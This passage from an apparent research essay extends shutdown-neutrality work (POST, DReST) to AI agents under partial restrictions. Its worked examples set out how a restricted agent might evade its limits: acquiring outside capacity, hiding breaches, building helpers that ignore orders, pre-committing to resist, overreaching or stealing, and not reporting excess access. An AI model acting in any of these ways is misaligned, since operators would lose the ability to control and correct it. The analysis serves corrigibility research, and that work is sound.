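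Trainers also can't combine limited gaps between neighbouring levels with unlimited gaps between distant ones. Suppose there are seven levels, from 100% down to 10% in steps of 15 points, and a gain of more than 10 units overcomes the gap between any two neighbours. If outcomes with suitable intermediate payoffs exist at the levels in between, then by transitivity a gain of more than 60 units overcomes the gap between the top and bottom levels, because it can be split into six steps of more than 10 units each. At full power, the agent produces 90 more units than at 10%, so it would give up almost 30 units to avoid the cut. An unlimited gap between the top and bottom therefore requires an unlimited gap between at least two neighbouring levels, which is the kind of sharp boundary this design was meant to avoid.

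A limited gap can also be hard to distinguish from an unlimited one. If trainers only test the agent on choices in which outputs differ by up to 40 units, an agent whose gap ends at 50 will choose at random, just as an agent with an unlimited gap would. The two agents would behave differently only when outputs differed by more than 50 units, which is outside the range tested.

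## Would a level-neutral agent keep to the level it is given?

An agent stops acting once operators shut it down, but a restricted agent goes on pursuing its goals. It should therefore stay within the level its operators set, as well as leave them free to set it. Level-neutrality helps keep operators free to set the level, because the agent never gives anything up to change what they set, but the agent might still work around the limit.

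Thorstad separates two similar requirements for shutdown: agents should shut down when someone asks them to, and they should not try to prevent the request. In the setting of Thornley's online post, pressing the button sends a signal that makes the agent shut down immediately, so the equipment ensures compliance. If the signal were only a request to stop, length-neutrality would not ensure that the agent complied. The trajectory would be the same length whether the agent stopped or carried on after the signal, so the agent could prefer to carry on.

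Experiments on shutdown also measure different things, with *ShutdownMod* testing compliance and Cullen and colleagues testing neutrality. According to an online summary of Cullen and colleagues' paper, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, agents trained to choose randomly between lengths were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, even in environments unlike those used in training. A similar result for restriction levels would not show that an agent stays within a spending cap. Researchers could test whether it does by inserting a restriction into a recorded run, as *ShutdownMod* does with shutdown requests, and checking what the agent does next.

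### Capacity from outside

Suppose an agent produces 3 units at the restricted level. It can get extra capacity from a source its operators don't control. Doing so uses 1 unit and adds 4, for a total of 6. The operators' order still stands, so the commanded level is the same whether or not the agent does this, and level-neutrality gives it no reason to refrain.

Uncertainty about the level makes little difference. In the table, the operators may return the agent to full power, where it produces 10 units without outside help.

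| Option | Restricted | Full | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Obtain capacity that is useful at both levels | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Obtain capacity that is useful only when restricted | 6 | 9 | 15 |

If the extra capacity is useful at both levels, Neutrality requires the agent to obtain it. If it is useful only when the agent is restricted, Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but under Neutrality+ with equal weights the agent still obtains it. Sorting runs by commanded level allows the agent to buy useful tools, but it also allows the agent to replace what its operators have taken away.

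An agent may also fail to act on an order because it overweights the chance that the order won't last. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's agents treat a tiny chance of persisting through a shutdown command as guaranteed. Something similar can happen with restrictions, for example when operators withdraw an agent's access to a database and ask it to hand over its unfinished work. Suppose handing over the work is worth 2 units if access stays withdrawn and nothing if the operators restore access, while keeping the work is worth 5 units if they restore access and nothing otherwise. Even if the chance of restoration is one in a thousand, Neutrality+ with equal weights makes the agent keep the work, since 5 is more than 2. Trainers could give restored access a much lower weight, but they would have to know in advance how rarely operators restore it.

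### Sorting by capacity as well as command

If trainers sort runs by actual capacity, getting outside capacity moves the agent to a different cell, so a neutral agent won't give up a unit to get it. But it also won't buy a tool its operators want it to have, as in the earlier example.

Trainers could instead sort runs by both the commanded level and the actual capacity. The agent would still refuse to give up output to gain outside capacity, but it would also refuse to give up output to comply. Suppose it is using extra processors when a restriction arrives, and it must give up 1 unit of output to try to return them. The attempt may fail, and the operators may reclaim the processors even if the agent does nothing. The table gives the agent's output under the restricted command.

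| Option | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Return the processors | 2 (probability 0.95) | 6 (probability 0.05) |
| Keep the processors | 3 (probability 0.05) | 7 (probability 0.95) |

Keeping the processors is better in both cells, so a neutral agent keeps them. Sorting runs by whether the agent obeyed would fail for the same reason. Operators want the agent to prefer obeying to disobeying, and putting obedient and disobedient runs in separate cells removes that preference.

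An agent can have this preference if runs with the same command are in the same cell. Thorstad's dog, for example, may prefer obeying a command to drop its find over refusing that command. Both histories include the command, so an agent with preferences only within commanded levels could also prefer to obey. It would have to learn this preference from some other part of its training.

### Training an aversion to exceeding the limit

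Trainers could try to make the agent dislike exceeding its limit. In the example above, this aversion would have to outweigh a gain of 3 units. If the outside capacity added 40 units instead of 4, the aversion would have to outweigh a gain of 39.

Thornley turned to incomplete preferences because trainers may not be able to produce a strong and general aversion, and the same difficulty arises here. In the online post, he adds two ways an agent might appear to have learned one. It might believe that manipulating a shutdown button doesn't work, and later discover that it does. Or it might treat its aversion as an obstacle to overcome, as a person might treat a fear of heights. A weak aversion is often enough for shutdown, but it may not be enough here, because the agent gains something by exceeding its limit.

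Level-neutrality also does less than length-neutrality to make the aversion generalise well. Thornley imagines training an agent to repair a broken shutdown button, which requires connecting ten wires. The training goes slightly wrong, and the agent is satisfied once it has connected nine. An agent that wants to keep running has a reason to stop at nine, because the button then doesn't work. A length-neutral agent has no such reason if a real repair takes no more effort than a fake one. But if a level-neutral agent's urge to comply with a restriction is satisfied once it has returned nine of ten processors, it still has a reason to stop at nine, because it can use the tenth to produce more at the same commanded level.

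### Enforcing the limit from outside

Operators can enforce the limit regardless of what the agent prefers, for example by having a separate system refuse its payments above a certain amount. This system would play the same role for spending as the button in Thornley's post does for shutdown.

Enforcement can be imperfect as long as the agent expects to lose more than it gains by trying to obtain outside capacity. If an attempt uses up 1 unit and adds 4 when it works, the agent tries only if the chance of success is above one in four. If success adds 40, the threshold falls to one in forty. By contrast, a length-neutral agent doesn't try to resist shutdown when resisting is worse at every length, even if it is almost certain to succeed.

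The enforcement system must also be out of the agent's reach. Disabling it wouldn't change the commanded level, so the agent would give up resources to disable it if the gain was large enough. Utility indifference, an earlier proposal for shutdown, has a related weakness. It gives an agent a compensating reward when a shutdown instruction arrives, so that the agent has no reason to influence the instruction. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) notes that such an agent need not have any incentive to preserve equipment used only during shutdown.

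How operators respond to a breach affects whether the agent hides it. Suppose hiding the outside capacity uses up another half unit, leaving the agent with 5.5 units instead of 6. If the operators respond to an open breach by removing the capacity without changing the commanded level, the agent ends up with only 2 units, so it gives up the half unit to hide. If they respond by shutting the agent down or lowering its commanded level, a neutral agent won't give up anything to avoid that. It breaches the limit openly, provided it expects to keep the outside capacity whenever they don't shut it down or lower its level. Operators may therefore teach the agent to be secretive if they remove the capacity quietly instead of using the official signal.

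### When resisting a restriction is costly

The earlier result that a level-neutral agent never resists a restriction depends on the assumption that, for every way of resisting, some way of accepting is better at one or more levels and worse at none. Thornley calls the corresponding condition for shutdown *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* and thinks it almost always holds, because resisting takes resources that the agent could use for its goal.

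The same argument applies to attempts to stop operators from ordering a restriction. An agent that spends an hour trying to talk an administrator out of a cut could have processed more invoices in that time at either level. Operators can help by ensuring that interference always takes some time or resources the agent could have used for its task. Hudson makes a similar recommendation in a footnote about another design, which doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so takes no time or resources.

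The argument fails for attempts to work around an order the agent has already received. Outside capacity helps the agent pursue its goal, so the resources it uses to obtain that capacity aren't wasted. The condition fails whenever the agent gains more from working around a restriction than it uses up in doing so. This is more likely under a severe restriction, because the agent has more capacity to regain.

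An agent can also gain by preparing for a restriction. Suppose it expects a cut in computing power next week. Doing its heaviest calculations this week would lose it 1 unit if the cut never comes and gain it 4 if it does, so under Neutrality+ with equal weights, it prepares. Its operators would probably be pleased. But if they were instead withdrawing access to records to protect customers' privacy, they would not want the agent to prepare by keeping what it had seen.

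### Accidents

Thornley's answer to the factory built on top of the shutdown button was to provide several ways of shutting the agent down. If there are three, and the agent has an independent 1% chance of blocking each, it has a one-in-a-million chance of blocking them all.

Restrictions need more controls for the same protection, because one control can't always replace another. A switch that cuts computing power, for example, can't disable email. With ten permissions and one control for each, the chance that the agent accidentally blocks at least one control is about 9.6%. Three controls for each permission reduce the chance that it blocks every control for any one permission to about one in 100,000, but require thirty controls in total. Operators can also shut the agent down as a fallback, but this interrupts its work.

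A commenter on Thornley's online post raises the problem that an agent may deceive people because deception serves its goal, and may avoid shutdown as a side effect. For example, an agent that exaggerates its results to win customers may also convince its operators that nothing is wrong. Adding more controls wouldn't help, because nobody would think to use them. Such deception is more likely to prevent a partial restriction than a shutdown, since operators often impose restrictions in response to small mistakes, which they would first have to notice.

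### Evidence of power

As with shutdown, an agent may take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose that if it accepts, it expects 3 units if it ends up restricted and 10 if it stays at full power. If it resists, it expects 2 units if restricted and 12 at full power. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent resists, because the two amounts add up to 14 for resisting and 13 for accepting.

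Thornley's reply that resistance would be feeble seems at least as strong for restrictions as for shutdown. Even an agent that ends up restricted should prefer to have made a feeble attempt rather than a determined one, because failing after a determined attempt would suggest it had less power. If each feeble attempt raised the chance of avoiding a restriction by 0.0001, as in Thornley's example, an agent that feebly resisted each of a thousand restrictions would avoid on average only 0.1 more of them than if it had accepted them all.

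He also points out that this kind of evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will respond, while resisting always has a downside. Restrictions are likely to happen more often than shutdowns, so an agent that remembers them could learn both sooner. But a run can have many possible histories of restriction, and Neutrality leaves the choice open if the agent expects to benefit from resisting in even one of them.

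### Agents that build other agents

An agent might create helpers because they are useful, and the helpers might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a neutral agent can make a capable helper most easily by copying itself, and the copy will be neutral too. To make a helper that isn't neutral, the agent would have to change the copy's parameters without damaging its abilities. This would probably require training, so the agent would face its own problem of making the helper do what it wants. People could also watch for such a project more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

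For restrictions, an exact copy can be a problem even if it is level-neutral. If operators restrict only the original agent, the copy stays at full power and the original can pass work to it. The copy wouldn't give anything up to avoid a restriction, but nobody has restricted it. Operators would have to keep track of everything the agent creates and apply each order to all of it, as well as to the agent.

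In the online post, Thornley gives a different reason why his agents would have little interest in making helpers that resist shutdown. Helpers that accept shutdown and those that resist it behave much the same until people want to shut them down. By then the original agent expects to be shut down soon too, so the difference hardly matters to it if it doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown. He thinks trainers would have to find a way to make it not care about that.

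Suppose an agent can build one of two helpers before it knows its restriction level. Both add 4 units at full power. When the operators order a restriction, one helper obeys and adds only 1 unit, while the other ignores the order and still adds 4. The restricted agent is still running when this difference appears. The table shows total output, leaving out the resources needed to build the helper, which are the same for both.

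| Helper | Restricted | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys restrictions | 4 | 14 |
| Ignores restrictions | 7 | 14 |

The helper that ignores restrictions is better at one level and no worse at the other, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. Trainers would need to give the agent an aversion worth more than 3 units to prevent this.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) gives a similar example for a stop signal. An agent in a car factory can build a second assembly line, run either by a sub-agent that stops when told to or by one that can't process the signal. The two cost the same. One of Holtman's agent designs is indifferent about building the line that can't be stopped, while another avoids it. The example also suggests a limit to Thornley's point about copying, because an unstoppable helper could be a simple program that can't receive orders, and the agent could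 make one without retraining a copy of itself.

Hudson sets a separate requirement for new agents. A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Level-neutrality would need a similar requirement that new agents be compliant as well as level-neutral.

An agent might also build a helper in secret. The commenter on Thornley's post imagines a paperclip agent that secretly builds a successor, because people who knew about the successor would fight it. They might also shut down the original agent, but a neutral agent ignores that possibility. Secrecy still helps the successor if the original survives, so Neutrality doesn't rule it out. Thornley replied that if an agent acts openly and people don't shut it down, this suggests they are more willing to cooperate than it had thought. That may be true of an agent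 that survives an obvious attempt to build a successor, but it is less convincing for restrictions, because operators can dismantle an agent's helper and leave the agent running at the same level.

### Managing the news

A neutral agent may also try to arrange in advance for its operators to restrict it after some kinds of news but not others. Thornley calls this *managing the news*, following Soares and colleagues. In his shutdown example, an agent makes $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and then a coin toss brings good or bad news. If the news is bad, the agent makes nothing at the third timestep and then shuts down. If the news is good, its operators will probably shut it down before the third timestep, but if they don't, it will make $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the news is good.

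| Outcome | Total | Probability without robot | Probability with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news, length 3 | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good news, length 2 | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good news, length 3 | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At length 2, the agent makes $2 with or without the robot. At length 3, it makes an average of $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because more of the longer runs now follow good news. If the robot costs nothing, Neutrality requires the agent to build it.

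After the toss, the agent would not pay to resist shutdown, whatever it learned. To resist, it would have to commit itself beforehand, which Thornley expects to be costly. If the robot costs $1, the average falls to $1 at length 2 and about $2.33 at length 3. Both are lower than without the robot, so the agent doesn't build it.

Restrictions can weaken the incentive, because the agent can still benefit from good news when restricted. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely. After bad news, the agent is equally likely to be restricted or at full power, and it produces 1 unit if restricted and 3 at full power. After good news, its chance of being restricted is 0.8, and it produces 4 units if restricted and 6 at full power. The agent can reduce the 0.8 chance to 0.2 by committing in advance to resist after good news. The table gives its average output at each level.

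| Plan | Restricted | Full | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Commit to resist after good news | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.7 |

The commitment moves good news from the restricted level to full power, so the agent's gain at full power equals its loss at the restricted level. With equal weights, the agent won't make the commitment if doing so uses any resources. But if the restriction were so severe that the agent produced only 1 unit even after good news, the commitment would raise the full-power average without changing the restricted one. A neutral agent would then have to make the commitment if it used no resources, as in the shutdown example. The earlier invoice agent had an even stronger incentive, because its plan raised both averages.

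Commitments may also be easier to make in ordinary office work than they are for Thornley's robot. An agent that schedules tasks, signs contracts or gives instructions to other programs can arrange now for something to happen later. Operators could make this harder by requiring approval for arrangements that would continue after a restriction, or by automatically cancelling such arrangements when lowering the agent's level.

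## What is lost if an agent does not care how restricted it is?

A neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid shutdown, so it won't give up a dishonest gain that makes shutdown likely. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next timestep, it will add another $100, whichever it chose. But if it steals, people will probably notice and shut it down before then.

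| Option | Early shutdown | Later shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) | $3 |

Stealing is better at both lengths, so the agent steals, and its user ends up $97 worse off on average.

Thornley accepts that this is a downside and gives three replies. First, unless developers can make an agent that always does what people want, any training method will sometimes lead to choices people dislike. Second, the damage is limited because the agent lets people shut it down afterwards. Third, they can then retrain it. If the agent comes to care about avoiding illegal acts, so that stealing is worth 0 at the first timestep instead of 2, working is better than stealing at both lengths. Developers therefore need to get the agent's neutrality right the first time, but they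 can correct its other preferences by trial and error.

### When overreaching leads to a restriction

Suppose an agent handles a company's purchases. It can follow its instructions, which adds 1 unit of income, or overreach by signing a contract without approval, which adds 2. Its operators will probably restrict it if it overreaches. Later, it will add another 100 units if unrestricted and 10 if restricted.

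| Option | Restricted | Unrestricted | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 11 (probability 0.01) | 101 (probability 0.99) | 100.1 |
| Overreach | 12 (probability 0.99) | 102 (probability 0.01) | 12.9 |

An agent does better by overreaching at each level of restriction, so an agent that is neutral about its level of restriction overreaches. Restricting it afterwards may stop it from signing another contract, but the prospect of being restricted does not deter it from signing the first one.

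Thornley's first reply applies here unchanged, but the second is weaker. Shutdown ends an agent's misconduct, but a restricted agent keeps working and may overreach in ways the restriction doesn't cover. For example, an agent that can no longer sign contracts might email suppliers and promise that the company will pay them. The third reply still works if the agent is also neutral about shutdown. But a restriction doesn't change the agent's preferences, so the operators would have to take it out of service and retrain it.

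Retraining also covers fewer kinds of overreaching than deterrence does. Trainers can correct the kinds they have seen or thought of, but an agent that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid anything it expects its operators to object to, including things its trainers never thought of.

However, an agent that wants to keep its access also has a reason to hide what it does. Suppose a cover-up uses half a unit and reduces the chance of a restriction to 0.01. An agent that maximises expected income would overreach and cover it up, because this yields 100.6 units on average, slightly more than working honestly. A level-neutral agent would overreach openly, so its operators would at least find out. It would not cover up the overreach because doing so would leave it with half a unit less at each level.

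Operators could also respond with a penalty that matters to the agent at its current level, such as cancelling the contract so that it adds nothing. Suppose they cancel the contract exactly when they restrict the agent. Overreaching then yields 10 units if restricted and 102 if not, against 11 and 101 for working. Neutrality doesn't determine the choice, and under Neutrality+ with equal weights the two options tie at 112. The penalty is weak because the agent expects it only at the restricted level. If the operators cancelled unauthorised contracts without changing the agent's level, the penalty would count at both levels and would deter the agent whenever the chance of cancellation was above one half.

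### Routine and temporary restrictions

The loss of deterrence matters less when restrictions have nothing to do with an agent's conduct. If a company cuts its agent's computing power to save money, it isn't trying to discourage anything.

Very short restrictions wouldn't deter an ordinary agent either. Suppose the purchasing agent's later income arrives evenly over a year. The agent then loses about a quarter of a unit for each day it is restricted, but gains one unit immediately by overreaching. An agent that maximises expected income would avoid overreaching only if the restriction lasted more than about four days. If operators typically suspend a permission for an afternoon, level-neutrality makes little difference to this choice.

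Small losses can add up, though. An agent that overreached every day could spend most of the year under some restriction. Operators can easily lift a restriction, but they may not be able to undo the action that led to it. For example, they could restore an agent's access to a database the next morning, but they might be unable to recover the records it deleted.

An agent can also learn from a restriction without being deterred by it. Thorstad's point that a shutdown request is evidence of people's concerns applies here too. If the purchasing agent cares about its operators' wishes, it can infer from a restriction that they object to unauthorised contracts, and avoid signing more. Level-neutrality doesn't prevent this, because the agent changes its behaviour to respect their wishes rather than to keep its access. But its trainers must first have made it care about those wishes.

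Operators may also want to extend an agent's access gradually as it proves reliable. A level-neutral agent won't make extra effort to earn more access, so operators lose one way of encouraging careful work. In return, they can trust the results of a trial more. An agent that wants more access has a reason to behave well until it gets it, whereas a level-neutral agent would make the same choices whether or not its access depended on them. Even so, a trial can't show how an agent would use powers it doesn't yet have.

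### Asking for more authority

Sometimes operators want an agent to ask for a higher level. Suppose an invoice agent will process 3,000 invoices without permission to look up suppliers' bank details, and 10,000 with it. Asking takes as long as processing ten invoices and raises the chance of getting the permission from 1% to 95%.

The agent would process 9,640 invoices on average if it asked and 3,070 if it said nothing. But asking would mean ten fewer invoices at each level of restriction, so a level-neutral agent doesn't ask. If asking took no time or effort, the agent would be indifferent and would ask only some of the time.

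The same issue arises in the existing work on length. Cullen and colleagues suggest giving agents clear ways to affect how long they run, such as requesting more time, and then training them with DReST. For shutdown, it helps if the agent won't give anything up to request more time. But an agent that treated requests for permission the same way would often leave its work unfinished without explaining why.

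A level-neutral agent might also fail to report mistakes in its restrictions. If an administrator set its spending cap at $100 instead of $1,000, it wouldn't take the trouble to point this out. Nor would it report that it had received an administrator's password by accident. Excess access is probably the more dangerous mistake because nothing goes wrong at first, whereas a cap that is too low soon causes delays that people notice.

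Trainers could deal with this by making the agent value reporting itself. Suppose it values telling its operators about a wrong setting as much as processing twenty invoices, whatever the operators then decide. Reporting is then better by ten invoices at each level of restriction, so the agent reports. Trainers would have to teach it to recognise genuine mistakes, or it might send many unnecessary reports.

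Operators could also rely less on the agent by having a system notify them whenever a limit blocks something the agent tries to do. These notifications wouldn't reveal excess access, which blocks nothing, so operators would still need to review permissions regularly.

One advantage is that an agent with no interest in a higher level won't exaggerate its needs or flatter an administrator to get more authority, if doing so takes any effort. When it reports a problem because it values accurate reporting, its operators have less reason to suspect that it is bargaining for power.

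### The safety tax

Thorstad calls performance lost for the sake of safety a *safety tax*, and argues that this tax is high for POST-agents. He compares them to a tax dodger because both ignore a consequence of their own choices. For POST-agents, that consequence is how long they run.

He gives an example based on the grids that Cullen and colleagues use in training. A run lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The longer run gives the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button, whereas a perfectly neutral one presses it only half the time.

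Both agents can get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares an agent's result with the best possible result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to do well on it. Thorstad concludes that Cullen and colleagues have compromised on the goal of making competent agents.

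He adds that the loss has no upper limit, since a designer can always put more coins within reach of the longer run. This is true of the number of coins, but an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths never loses more than half of what it could have collected. The proportion could be larger for restriction levels. If there were four levels and all the coins were at the highest, an agent that chose evenly among the levels would lose three quarters of the coins.

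Thornley can reply that this random choice is a feature of training. In deployment, an agent's actions only change how likely each length is, so its choices are between same-length lotteries. But this doesn't remove the loss, and can even increase it. Suppose pressing the button means missing a coin worth 1, while a longer run offers other coins worth 100. If pressing makes the longer run certain, an agent that presses half the time collects 50.5 on average. Now suppose pressing only raises the chance of a longer run from 0.01 to 0.99. An agent that maximises expected coins presses the button and collects 99 on average. A neutral agent never presses it, because pressing would lose it the coin worth 1 at each length, and it collects 2 on average.

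A better reply is that the agent's operators can usually decide how long it runs. In the grid, only the agent can press the button. In practice, operators who wanted the other hundred coins could leave the agent running, and a neutral agent would collect them. Much is therefore lost only when a longer run depends on the agent's own actions.

This is less reassuring for restriction levels. Operators need no special knowledge to leave an agent running, but to choose the right permissions they may need details of the task that only the agent has. If it doesn't ask for what it needs, they may not know what to grant. Level-neutrality could therefore reduce an agent's usefulness more than length-neutrality does, unless trainers find a way to get the agent to request the permissions it needs.

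Thornley also argues that neutral agents can make long-term investments, as in the earlier example where an agent gave up $1 now to add $3 later. An agent can also invest when its restriction level is uncertain. Suppose it can either write a program that will be worth 3 units at full power and nothing when restricted, or spend the same time on work worth 1 unit at either level. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, it writes the program, because the program's value across the two levels adds up to 3 and the work's adds up to 2. But if the choice were between that work and passing a security test that would make full power more likely, it would do the work, because the test adds nothing to what it can achieve at either level.

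Thornley compares neutral agents to someone who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying, but still saves money and makes plans. A level-neutral agent is more like an employee who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of promotion. They might still do their job well, but they wouldn't prepare for a promotion interview.

Whether level-neutrality is worth the loss of usefulness depends partly on how often agents would resist without it, as Thorstad points out. *ShutdownMod* gives developers a way to screen agents for resistance to shutdown before deployment, and similar tests could cover restrictions. If an agent reliably accepted restrictions for other reasons, making it level-neutral would reduce its usefulness for little benefit. The case for neutrality is stronger when developers suspect that an agent behaves well only because it recognises the tests.

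### Greedy neutrality

Thornley compares POST to a view in population ethics, which is the branch of moral philosophy about outcomes in which different people exist. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader defends a form of utilitarianism that compares outcomes only when they contain the same number of people. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's happiness, so it can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one. Bader objects that total utilitarianism treats people as containers for happiness. He argues that creating a happy person makes nobody better off, because we can't compare existing with not existing in terms of what is good for that person.

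Grouping outcomes by the number of people is like grouping runs by length, since both allow comparisons only within a group. But Bader's reason for refusing to compare across groups doesn't apply to restriction levels. A company can compare 10,000 invoices processed at full power with 3,000 processed under a restriction, and it prefers the 10,000. For the sake of safety, trainers would give the agent no preference between levels, even though the people it works for have one.

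Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* raises a problem for views of this kind. Many people think that adding a person with a reasonably good life makes the world neither better nor worse, which Broome calls the *intuition of neutrality*. This can't mean that the two worlds are equally good, because then adding a person with a better life and adding the same person with a worse life would each be as good as adding nobody, and so as good as each other. Thornley used similar reasoning to show that an agent can't be indifferent between one short run and several long runs of different value. In both cases, the natural solution is to treat the options as incomparable.

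But Broome argues that this makes neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out harms. The table illustrates his argument with invented levels of wellbeing. Everyone else is equally well off in all three worlds.

| World | A man who exists in every world | An extra woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | does not exist |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 7 |

Suppose the woman's existence is neutral at either level of wellbeing, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the woman gains more than the man loses and wellbeing is more equal. So C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the man is worse off and the woman exists, which is supposedly neutral. A bad change and a neutral one should together be bad, but here the neutral change has cancelled out the bad one.

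According to Harvard University's summary of a lecture by Broome, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, greedy neutrality threatens to override moral assessments of any policy that changes the population. Broome concludes that the intuition of neutrality is mistaken as a view about which outcomes are better. But Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, argues that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality, and Qizilbash, in *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, also defends the intuition against some of Broome's objections.

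An agent's preferential gaps between restriction levels are greedy too. A level-neutral agent has no preference between getting 102 units of income for sure at full power and getting 12 for sure when restricted, so the change of level cancels a loss of 90 units. If the same thing happened whenever an action affected the agent's chance of being restricted, its preferences would be useless, because almost anything it did could change that chance slightly.

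Neutrality+ prevents this when the agent's options share the same possible levels, because a loss at any level counts against an option and changing the probabilities can't cancel it. The invoice agent, for example, refuses to give up a thousand invoices to make full power more likely. It treats a bad change combined with a neutral one as bad, as Broome thinks one should.

But Neutrality+ only partly avoids the objection. Under it, an agent counts losses within a level but ignores those from moving between levels. If the purchasing agent overreaches, it will probably lose 90 units of later income because of the restriction, but that loss doesn't affect its choice.

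Operators depend on this greediness to keep the agent from resisting restrictions. The purchasing agent accepts a restriction that reduces its income by 90 units because it ignores the loss, but this also means that the loss doesn't deter it from overreaching. If trainers made it care about the lost income, it would use its authority more carefully, but it would also have a reason to resist the restriction. To make it careful without giving it that reason, they would have to train it to dislike the act of overreaching, as Thornley proposes for stealing.

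## Can the reward scheme that trains length-neutrality be adapted to levels?

An ordinary reward scheme can't train an agent to lack a preference between restriction levels. If full power yields more reward than reduced power, the agent learns to choose full power every time. Length poses the same problem, since longer runs usually yield more reward. DReST, the scheme used to train length-neutral agents, addresses this by making the reward for each length depend on how often the agent has already chosen it.

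### How DReST works

The agent repeats the same task many times. Thornley and colleagues call each repetition a *mini-episode* and the whole series a *meta-episode*. On the coin-collecting grids described earlier, the reward in mini-episode *i* for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where

- *N* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series with the same length as this one,
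- *k* is the number of lengths the agent can choose between,
- *m* is the greatest total value of coins it could collect in a run of the chosen length, and
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The term (*i* − 1)/*k* is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its choices evenly. The scheme reduces the reward for choosing a length again if the agent has chosen it more often than that, and increases the reward if the agent has chosen it less often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of the first ten mini-episodes. In the eleventh, the scheme multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if it chooses the long one again and by 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69 if it chooses the short one.

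Dividing by *m* prevents an agent from getting more reward in long runs just because it has time to collect more coins. Before the discount, an agent that collects everything it can in a short run gets the same reward as one that does so in a long run.

The agent must also be unable to remember its earlier choices. If it remembered them, it would alternate between short and long runs, which varies the length without any randomness. Thornley and colleagues therefore make the mini-episodes look identical to the agent, so it can only vary the length by choosing at random. In a series of two mini-episodes with λ = 0.9, an agent that always picks the same length earns 1.949 in total, one that tosses a coin earns 2.001 on average, and one that could alternate would earn 2.054.

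Once the agent has chosen a length, its reward is proportional to the coins it collects, so it earns the most by reliably taking the route with the most coins for that length. In Thornley's behavioural sense, it then has preferences only between runs of the same length.

### Measuring usefulness and neutrality

Thornley and colleagues use one measure for each half of this behaviour. If *L* is the length of a run and *C* is the value of the coins collected, the measures are

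- usefulness = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*)/max E(*C* | *L* = *l*)
- neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

where the sums run over the possible lengths. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" depends on the length it chose. Suppose an agent chooses each of two lengths half the time, collecting everything in short runs and three quarters of what it could in long ones. Its usefulness is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.875. This is the measure that Thorstad criticises in his safety-tax objection.

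Neutrality here is the Shannon entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. I will call this the *neutrality score* to distinguish it from Thornley's condition, which is also called neutrality. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A high score shows only that the agent chooses randomly when its choice fully determines the length.

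### Is an even choice always best?

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for any series of more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximises expected DReST reward also maximises the usefulness and neutrality scores. But calculating the expected reward from the formula gives a different result for long series.

Suppose an agent chooses each length *l* with probability *p*ₗ and always collects everything available. Its expected reward in mini-episode *i* is

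λ^(−(*i* − 1)/*k*) × Σ *p*ₗ(1 − (1 − λ)*p*ₗ)^(*i* − 1)

The table adds this up over a whole series with two lengths and λ = 0.9.

| Mini-episodes in the series | Even choice | 30% one length, 70% the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 32 | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| 64 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

With 64 mini-episodes, the uneven choice earns slightly more because the reward for a neglected length grows exponentially. An agent can therefore gain by choosing that length rarely and collecting a very large reward when it does. In much longer series, the best policy would be very uneven.

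This problem is probably manageable. Trainers can keep the series short or λ close to 1. The argument from random choice to neutrality also doesn't require the agent to choose each option with equal probability. Cullen and colleagues note that the neutrality score only has to be non-trivial, and that a low λ with a long series makes training unstable anyway.

### Experiments on grids

In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a run lasts four timesteps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coins' value. Each agent completed 2,048 series of 64 mini-episodes. They used REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Standard methods that learn the value of each action wouldn't have worked,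 because they can't learn to choose at random.

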